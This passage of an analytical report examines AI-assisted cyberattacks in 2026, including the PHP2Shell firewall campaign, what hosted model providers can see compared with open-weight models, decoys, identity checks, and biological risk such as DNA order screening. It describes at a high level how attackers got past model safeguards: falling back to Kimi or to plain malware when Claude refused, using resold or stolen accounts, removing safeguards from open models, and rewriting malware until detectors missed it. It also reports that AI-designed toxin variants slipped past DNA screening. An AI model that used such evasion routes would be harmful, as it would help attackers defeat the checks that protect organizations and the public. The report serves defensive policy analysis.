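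The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw called Fragnesia to get full control. The whole sequence took under 15 minutes per machine. On 22 of the firewalls, they seem to have only left a way back in. The other two belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government, and the attackers moved from one of them into the organization's internal network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. Palo Alto Networks' researchers verified the findings and said the campaign affected about 0.02% of the company's installed devices.

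The victims had left their management pages open to the internet, which Palo Alto Networks advises against. Researchers had disclosed Fragnesia in May, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that the company released its own fixes on November 25, a month after the attacks. Customers who had installed the PHP fix were already safe from this route. On October 26, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both PHP flaws to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are confirmed to have exploited. The catalog does not include the number of victims.

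Hacktron followed four other emergencies that became public in the same week as PHP2Shell:

- Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had released a fix in early August. A researcher published a description of the flaws on October 16, and a day later attackers were installing programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.
- Brotli, a widely used compression tool, had a flaw that CISA listed as exploited. The security company ELLIO replayed one attacker's method 50 times in its laboratory, and the final step failed every time.
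- GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, fixed a flaw that nobody has publicly reported exploiting. Attackers did try to use an earlier one.
- eMudhra, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, had eight weak keys. Chrome blocked them within two hours, and nobody found evidence of misuse.

Plex's users are the clearest example of people harmed by a flaw that already had a fix. Hacktron suggests that attackers benefit when vulnerable code is in a product the owner doesn't think of as theirs to repair, such as a firewall or a media server. By October 28, the Dutch cyber security center was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

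### Why weren't there more break-ins?

The difficulty of the attack is part of the answer. Most operating systems load programs at different memory locations each time they run, so an attacker who can corrupt the memory still has to find the right location. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems, and that people had produced many of them carelessly with AI. The developer Elias Taylor made a similar argument on the day of the fixes, according to TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Some public exploits assumed unsafe settings, and others needed a second flaw in the website or merely crashed it. In 2021, by contrast, attackers could exploit the Log4Shell flaw by getting a single line of text into a program's log.

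The difficulty can be overcome. Wiz and the monitoring company Datadog demonstrated attacks that did not require a flaw in the website, and VulnCheck built an exploit that got past memory shuffling on several versions of PHP.

In the test described in Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, only frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target. Claude Mythos 5.1 took about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol just over six. GLM-5.3 got code running locally but hadn't broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step. This was one test on one target, but it suggests that in October defenders still had a useful lead over attackers relying on open-weight models.

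A skilled group doesn't need the model to do everything. The firewall attackers obtained and decrypted the firewall's software, extracted its copy of PHP, mapped the memory of nine versions and tested their exploit in a laboratory.

Hacktron also suggests that many criminals had little reason to bother, because stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell and stealing them risks prison. Cryptocurrency and access keys for AI services are much easier to turn into money. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, says attackers have historically used only 5% to 6% of known vulnerabilities and that he sees no sign of an increase, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability*. He adds that the time between a public demonstration and its appearance in attack kits has shrunk from one or two months to hours or days. Attackers may therefore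 be as selective as before but leave owners much less time to respond.

The emergency response probably also prevented some attacks. This makes the low number of victims hard to interpret, because there would be few victims whether the danger was overrated or the defense succeeded.

### Campaigns that criminals automated with AI

While defenders were fixing PHP, several reports described criminals using AI to run large parts of an attack. The Center for AI Safety summarizes an October 19 Reuters report about a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies on their own. It also describes Microsoft's announcement two days later that a hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organizations. The Center doesn't name the model behind either campaign. For the attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions, Mother Jones lists models from Anthropic,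 Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Campaign | Reported scale | Open-weight or hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal with AI agents (Reuters) | More than 100 companies broken into | Unknown |
| ARTEX (Microsoft) | Hundreds of organizations targeted | Unknown |
| Latin American financial institutions (The Information) | 400 institutions attacked | Both kinds of developer: Anthropic's models are hosted, and Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi models |
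| Palo Alto Networks firewalls (Dream) | 24 firewalls and a management server taken over | The attackers used DeepSeek and Kimi, which are available both ways. Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit |

The scales aren't comparable, because a targeted organization may keep the attacker out. None of these accounts mentions GLM-5.3. Even in the Latin American attacks, where the developers are known, at least some of the help came from a hosted model whose provider could have refused to help or closed the account. Mother Jones concludes that open-weight models aren't the only cause for concern.

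The Center for AI Safety also blames AI for a wave of attacks on South Korean and Japanese companies. Nobuo Miwa, who runs a Japanese security company, compared the attacks to carpet bombing because AI doesn't get tired. His comparison describes their scale, which even a fairly weak model could increase, and doesn't show whether attackers had gained any new ability.

### What people had predicted

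Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the most optimistic reading. In early October he argued that if Mythos Preview had accidentally become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the existing rise in incidents would have sped up, but without a sudden jump in risk. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He said that warnings about open-weight models were predictions that events could prove wrong.

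Three weeks later, after several emergencies, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought harm requires several things to go wrong at once, since even Epoch AI's Firefox exploit works only on someone who visits the attacker's page.

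Critics told Lambert that nobody had predicted a true disaster, so he collected quotations. Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said such abilities would soon spread and the fallout "could be severe". Lambert considered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable for predicting chaos from a flood of new exploits. He thought the chaos had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products.

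The Center for AI Safety said a striking rise in serious incidents had closely followed the growth of AI's hacking skills. It warned that if defenses adapt too slowly, there could be a dangerous period when many flaws are widely known and nobody can repair them quickly enough.

| Who | Prediction | What happened in the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Similar abilities would soon spread, and the effects could be severe | They spread in under five months. Attackers entered a US government-affiliated network, but with no known help from GLM-5.3 |
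| Wiblin, April | A disaster if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview | Criminals gained access to a comparable model. The October campaigns hit hundreds of organizations, which is serious but short of the disaster he described |
| Lambert, early October | More incidents, without a jump in risk | More incidents, and emergency repairs costly enough that he reconsidered "fine" |
| Center for AI Safety, late October | A dangerous period if repairs are too slow | Censys, which scans the internet, found in November that over half of more than 50 million exposed PHP servers still lacked the fix |

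These predictions are hard to score. Anthropic said only that the effects could be severe, which a few quiet months can't refute, and Lambert concedes that he should have defined "fine". He was also describing an open-weight Mythos Preview in April, which didn't happen. It would have arrived before Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes, before Glasswing's partners had searched their own products and before most companies had heard of the danger. If GLM-5.3 did little damage in September, that may partly be because defenders had used the five months to prepare.

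### Why the evidence settles little

The experiment had been running for only three months by the end of November. Attackers keep using a flaw after news coverage fades, and many servers are still vulnerable. The Censys figure for November 19, reported in Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026), is much worse than Wiz's measurements from the first week suggested. The two companies may be looking at different machines, and a scan that judges servers by version number can overcount, because some Linux distributors add a fix without changing the number. If the Censys figure is even roughly right, millions of servers will still be vulnerable when attackers get models that can adapt the exploit.

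Researchers also have no comparison group, because everyone could download GLM-5.3 at the same time. Comparing the months before and after August doesn't isolate the model's effect, because hosted models were improving too and defenders were using them. Ransomware was already increasing before GLM-5.3 existed, so a further rise wouldn't show that the model had made any difference. Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but thinks thefts are too common in that industry to reveal much about AI.

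The number of new flaws found depends mostly on how hard people look for them. Mother Jones reports that big technology companies and open-source projects now disclose about 600 critical vulnerabilities in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago. Google's researchers say the monthly rate of all public disclosures has doubled this year because of AI. Defenders find many of these flaws in order to fix them, so a rising count could mean software is becoming safer.

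OpenAI says it has found several other significant vulnerabilities that it is still working to fix, and it expects such findings to increase sharply. According to Cybernews' *PHP plagued by critical RCE vulnerabilities again*, PHP released fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities in its newest version on November 19, and its developers considered some of them as dangerous as PHP2Shell, so there could be more months like October even if attackers do nothing differently.

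Successful attacks take longer to become known than failed ones because skilled intruders try not to be noticed. The firewall attackers left a way back into 22 machines and apparently did nothing else there, so the owners had little to notice. Amazon advised PHP users to check their records back to October 17, since installing the fix doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. Some victims may not discover an October break-in until well into 2027.

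Even a victim who finds the intruder may never learn which AI model, if any, the intruder used. Dream could list DeepSeek and Kimi among the firewall attackers' tools because it had recovered the attackers' files and logs.

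## Can defenders see attacks run on models they do not host?

A company that hosts a model receives every request before the model answers, so unlike Dream, it doesn't have to recover an attacker's files. Like a mail provider, it can refuse a request and use one customer's abuse to recognize abuse by others.

### What the provider of a hosted model sees

The provider receives every *prompt* (whatever a user sends to the model) and everything the model sends back. When the model works as an agent, that includes the commands it issues and usually their results. The provider also knows which account made the request, the IP address it came from and how the customer pays.

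Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single account would show. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who were allegedly using Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's own models. The requests came from over 3,500 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than 500 a day, which might pass for an ordinary business customer's use.

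A provider that finds misuse can close accounts, cancel stolen credentials, warn victims, tell the police and adjust its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search around the clock for unknown flaws in network and security products. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group tested its exploits on copies of the products in its own laboratory, so no victim could have noticed this part of the work. Anthropic could see the work because it ran on Claude, and banned the accounts.

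Recording misuse is easier than recognizing it, though. Another group, whose methods matched those of Russian state hackers, targeted more than 20 organizations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Other attackers used stolen *API keys*, codes that let a program use a customer's account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang used a key taken from one victim to attack more organizations for about three weeks. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack European political groups for a month, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

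In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool for a month of data theft and extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations. Such reports include only the cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish, and no provider can count the attacks it missed.

### The campaign against Latin American banks

Hosted models also failed to stop the campaign against financial institutions in Latin America. Straiker, the security company that uncovered the campaign, published its findings in *CARLIY0S* on October 21. A criminal group called CyberCartel had built a system in which five programs using xAI's Grok gathered stolen credentials and four roles based on Claude compared ways to attack and chose one.

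The group had also prepared for models that refused tasks despite its claim to be running a test. According to SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, if Claude refused a task, the system passed it to Moonshot's Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, the system deployed malicious code instead. A refusal by one provider's model therefore did little to hinder the attackers.

Straiker learned all this by getting into the group's systems. It found a database of 4,493 stolen records and over 270 reports on victims' weaknesses from May to September. Anthropic investigated and blocked the group after Straiker sent it the findings, SBS reports. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) adds that Anthropic revoked a compromised credential, so the account holder may have been another victim. Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel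 hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

The figure of more than 400 institutions counts targets, and Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautions that nobody has independently verified how many the group broke into. The number of break-ins can be much smaller. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike tracked attacked more than 200 organizations and got into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

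Hosting still made a difference once somebody raised the alarm, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access to Claude.

### From resellers to the attacker's own computer

Some use of hosted models is already hard to trace. A service called Poison Claude sells access to Claude for 5% to 15% of the official price and takes payment in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). Its operators pool accounts opened with free credits and send each customer's request through one of them. The real provider still receives the prompts, but it doesn't know the buyer's name, and one buyer's work may be spread across many accounts.

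When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider is involved. The user can remove the safeguards or download a version with them already removed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the group with the two undergraduates had run its search for flaws on a downloaded model, there would have been no provider to read its prompts or close its account, and the first sign visible to outsiders might have been a break-in.

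Hosting companies that offer other developers' models fall between these two cases, as do cloud companies that rent out servers where customers install whatever they like.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's service, through a reseller | The developer and the reseller | The reseller, perhaps only by a cryptocurrency payment | The developer, one account at a time |
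| Another company's hosting service | The host, if it keeps or inspects them | The host | The host |
| A rented server | Usually only the renter | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| The attacker's own computer | Only the attacker | Nobody | Nobody |

Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying computers that ran open models and were reachable from the internet. The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. In hundreds of cases, somebody had deliberately removed the safeguards. The researchers could see this only because the owners had left their machines exposed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the unwatched computing power to an iceberg.

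Attackers can also break into someone else's cloud account and use its servers. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) describes a November 2025 case in which an intruder gained administrator rights over a victim's Amazon cloud account in about eight minutes. The intruder checked that the account kept no log of calls to AI models, used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta at the victim's expense, and then started a powerful GPU server on the same account.

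### Signs at the target

Attackers have to interact with the victim's machines to steal or damage anything, whichever AI model they use. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, the tool in Microsoft's October announcement. ARTEX works with whatever AI model its user connects to it. It produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), but some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. An alarm therefore helps little if security staff read it hours later.

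A stronger AI can help because the evidence is already in the victim's logs, but there are too few people to read them. The AI could connect a strange login with a large download and, with the owner's prior permission, isolate the machine at once. A system that looks only for known malicious files would do worse. Anthropic found that the suspected Russian group had agents check whether security products flagged its malware, then rewrite the code until they didn't.

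Decoys give defenders clearer evidence because nobody has a legitimate reason to break into one. Amazon's decoy network records nearly two billion interactions a day. The median time before a new decoy attracted an attack aimed at AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

One decoy imitated a server that supplies tools to AI agents. An intruder stole the planted credentials, tested them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that Amazon thought, with moderate confidence, that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and an ordinary script couldn't have used tools it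 wasn't written for. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed its approach. Such timing suggests that an AI was involved, but it doesn't show which one or where it ran.

Defenders can occasionally use decoys to see the requests that a model provider would have seen. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes agents running on ARTEX that, from October 3, stole API keys from exposed AI applications and used them to pay for more theft. Some of the agents' requests went to decoys that Amazon had disguised as services for reaching AI models. The requests contained the agents' working memory, including records of hundreds of targets, and Amazon warned the customers who might be affected. By then it was November 5, about a month after the campaign began.

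Decoys are much more reliable at catching attackers who sweep the internet than those who pick their victims. Suppose 30,000 decoys are spread at random among the internet's 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. An attacker who tries a million random addresses has a 99.9% chance of hitting at least one decoy. An attacker who tries 240, the number of firewalls selected in the October campaign, has about a 0.2% chance, and less if the attacker has checked that the targets are real. Amazon's decoys caught an early attempt on PHP, but that did little to help find the people behind it.

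### Records, money and people

Cloud companies can sometimes connect an attack with a customer. Researchers at Arctic Wolf found attackers running a version of ARTEX on Alibaba Cloud servers, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX control panels. By early November researchers had counted over 1,600, and the true number is probably far higher, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). If a panel is on a rented server, the cloud company can look up who pays for that server.

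Stronger AI is useful for this kind of search. Computertrends reports that Amazon combines data from its decoys with traffic records from its own network, uses AI models to look for unusual patterns, and automatically turns the results into detection rules. The method depends on having a great deal of traffic to compare, which a small hosting company doesn't have.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face know much less about what happens after a download. The security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million of Hugging Face's public model repositories and found five "uncensored" models that somebody had rigged to attack the people who ran them. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by November 27, when all five were still available, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A hub's records can show that people want models without safeguards, but they don't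 show whether a downloader is a criminal or a curious student, and they omit copies that people pass on privately.

Tracing payments looked promising against spam, but it is harder when extortionists demand cryptocurrency. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of transfers, and AI can help investigators sort through it, but the record shows account addresses instead of names. Payment also comes after the theft, and a spy may have no reason to demand it.

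Defenders can learn even less about a cyberattack from physical purchases. A small open-weight model needs only one GPU, and an order for one looks like a gamer's. A gang that needs many chips can rent them or use a victim's. Biological attacks, by contrast, need physical materials, so suppliers can screen DNA orders.

Investigators can sometimes learn from people what machines don't record. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. But an informant has to know about an attack, and Anthropic describes individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Such campaigns leave fewer accomplices who could go to the police.

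Investigators have probably learned the most about which models criminals use from the criminals' carelessness. CrowdStrike could study four groups that attacked health care and government targets because all four had left their AI systems open on the web, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Researchers at Cisco's security group Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that one attacker abandoned a model that had refused a task and gave the task to an uncensored model, which completed it. If that attacker had deleted the logs, a stronger AI would have had nothing to analyze.

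### Why incident counts understate local models

Most public evidence about AI misuse comes from settings where someone can see the prompts. Anthropic has analyzed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on activity Google observes on its own Gemini models. Talos's logs came from programs that use cloud-based models. A count based on such sources will include few people who run a model on their own computers.

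An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose criminals run 1,000 campaigns, half with hosted models and half with local ones. Providers detect 40% of the hosted campaigns, which is 200. Investigators identify the model in 5% of the remaining 800, which adds 15 hosted campaigns and 25 local ones. Local models then account for 25 of the 240 publicly known campaigns, or about 10%, when their real share is half.

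Evidence from sources other than model providers is mixed on which models attackers use. The four groups in CrowdStrike's sample mostly used versions of Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models. When the FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, led by DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Both samples overrepresent groups that secure their own systems badly. Hosting companies also offer DeepSeek's models, so an attacker who uses one isn't necessarily running it locally.

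Some supposedly private tools depend on hosted models. Google found that a criminal toolkit advertised as custom-made ran on public models including Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Nobody knows what share of attacks use local models, and the lack of publicly documented attacks using GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that criminals weren't using it.

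### Checking customers

Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The training reports would not cover an attacker who downloads a finished model and only runs it. Identity checks would cover that attacker if they rented a server, but not if they ran the model on a computer at home.

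Determined attackers can get past such checks. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, to reach Claude from China. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who sent people to a fake verification site that passed their details to a real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session. SC Media's *iProov uncovers AI-driven cybercrime operation* reports that others use deepfake video. When an intruder uses a victim's cloud account, as in the eight-minute case, even a perfect check identifies the victim rather than the intruder.

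The checks would also cost small hosting companies more per customer than they would cost Amazon, and each company would hold copies of identity documents that thieves might try to steal. Exempting small customers would reduce both problems, but it would also exempt an attacker who rents only one GPU. Checks on customers who rent many GPUs seem easier to justify. They would affect fewer people and, if cloud companies in other countries also required them, make large automated campaigns harder to run anonymously.

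### Reporting misuse and sharing data

Anthropic tells authorities about misuse when it considers that appropriate. A legal duty to report would give governments a fuller count of misuse, including from providers that would rather not report it. The difficulty is that few users are criminals. If a provider has ten million customers, 1,000 of them criminals, and its detector catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 950 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people.

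A stronger model could review the flagged accounts and remove many of the mistakes. Security work is especially hard to judge because testing a system's defenses can look the same as attacking it. Claude's safeguards mistook Hugging Face's analysis of a break-in to its own systems for an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A duty to report only confirmed attacks, with penalties for careless accusations, would protect more people from false reports but produce fewer early warnings.

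Even without a new law, a provider can see a lot that users never meant to show it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude. In one, a user whom Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese military asked whether a person followed by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Other traffic, relayed through DeepSeek, exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Some people choose open-weight models to keep such material away from providers, and stricter reporting would give more people a reason to do so.

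Brockman has suggested that governments may need to monitor internet infrastructure far more than they do now, according to Mother Jones. More monitoring could reveal attacks on small organizations that nobody else is watching. It would also let officials see a great deal of innocent people's traffic, and it wouldn't show what someone types into a model on their own computer.

Sharing evidence of past attacks intrudes less. Straiker's findings let Anthropic cut off CyberCartel, and the FBI published signs of ARTEX intrusions so that organizations could search their own logs. An independent researcher also released free detection rules. Sharing also works for attacks by local models, because the evidence comes from the victims' machines. But recipients need somebody to act on the evidence, and senders must first remove any personal data about victims that the logs may contain. Rules that match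 a particular file also stop working as soon as attackers rewrite it, so descriptions of behavior, such as a new administrator account followed by a mass download, are likely to stay useful for longer.

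## Does a stronger system help against biological threats?

A million servers can download the same software repair on the same day, each in seconds, but to protect people from a disease, someone has to design a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and give it to one person at a time. In a city of a million people, 200 nurses who each vaccinated 100 people a day would need 50 days to reach everyone, even if all the doses arrived on the first morning.

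An infection also spreads with no further effort from whoever released it. Owners of vulnerable PHP servers could take them offline until the fix arrived, but a city can't keep everyone at home for months without enormous harm. A properly repaired software flaw also stays repaired, whereas immunity can fade and a virus can mutate.

Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. A person can search for software flaws entirely on a private computer, but someone planning a biological attack eventually has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Defenders can intervene at that point, regardless of which AI model the attacker used or where it ran.

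### A hundred days of doubling

The international target for having a vaccine ready against a new disease is 100 days. If infections double every week, they multiply by 2^(100/7), or about 20,000, in that time. The table shows what happens if health officials identify an outbreak when 100 people are infected.

| Infections double every | Growth in 100 days | Infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 140-fold | 14,000 |
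| 7 days | About 20,000-fold | 2 million |
| 5 days | About 1 million-fold | 100 million |

The calculation leaves out saturation (when a virus starts to run out of people to infect) and everything people do to slow the spread. It therefore describes the early weeks of an outbreak better than the later ones. If infections double every week, even a two-week delay in a vaccine means four times as many infections by the time it arrives.

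Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of the Covid virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A deliberate outbreak could get off to a faster start than a natural one, so he thinks even a vaccine in 100 days would come much too late.

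### How much do models help a novice?

Most tests of dangerous biological ability measure a model's knowledge, and models do very well on them. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a person with good advice can still fail at the lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, using a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Everyone worked alone for up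 to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Few did, and the AI group did slightly worse.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
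|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The groups differ by only one person, which is weak evidence of which group had the advantage. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, makes the same point about lucky participants. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

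Other measures favored the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure. Still, it is evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer.

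The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt: obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the leading developers founded, helped pay for the work and had a seat on its advisory board, but did not control the design.

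One possible reason the models didn't help more is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single model. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organizations, later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A better model can correct bad advice, but it may do much less for someone who lacks the manual skills.

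A separate experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biological problems solved at a computer. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI improved novices' knowledge much more than their ability to do laboratory work.

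Developers themselves have been more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the trial and Anthropic may not have measured the same thing. Anthropic responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 and its successors with stricter protections. Amodei also thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process of making a weapon. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that serious biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos Preview had revealed.

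As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models was publicly known. This gap is serious because anyone can now download models that are probably stronger than the ones in the trial. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is newer than every model the participants used. Nobody has shown that this parity extends to laboratory help. But the trial's reassuring result comes from a summer when the best models were hosted ones, and it can't be applied to the open-weight models of late 2026.

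### Checking orders for DNA

The clearest chokepoint in biology is the ordering of synthetic DNA, which companies make from sequences that researchers send as text files. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and other responsible sellers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

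Comparison against a database catches a dangerous sequence when it resembles a known one. But proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job, and AI design tools are good at producing such alternatives. A screening program can therefore miss a redesigned protein, just as a plagiarism checker can miss a careful paraphrase.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues found the problem in October 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they used AI to produce variants of a known toxin and submitted the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all of the sequences passed the companies' screening. A biosecurity official from the National Security Council, which advises the US president, saw the paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it.

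The researchers kept the details of the gap private, much as a security team does with an unpatched flaw, and worked with the companies on a larger test. They published it two years later as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the screening software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The companies then updated the software and repeated the test. The updated tools caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports.

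This is a small example of defenders using a head start. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the fixes reached screening companies before the paper appeared. The researchers had a head start because they looked first and kept quiet, not because they had a better model. They used open-source design tools that anyone could run. They also needed only a few companies to cooperate, whereas PHP's developers had to reach the owners of millions of servers, and details leaked before the fix was out.

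The team tested everything on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. Even a 3% miss rate is a concern, because a single miss could be dangerous. A customer who kept trying would set off an alarm almost every time, which offers some protection if somebody acts on the alarms. The fix also helps only where suppliers install it, and Hindustan Times warns that someone has to keep paying for updates as design tools improve.

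One scientist told the Science Media Centre that screening will need to predict which entirely new proteins could be dangerous. This is a harder problem because such a protein might resemble nothing in a database. A stronger AI system could help most here, since screeners would have to judge what a sequence does without a similar one to compare it with. Leading developers could also use their best models to generate test cases for the screening companies before comparable design tools spread.

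### Who has to screen?

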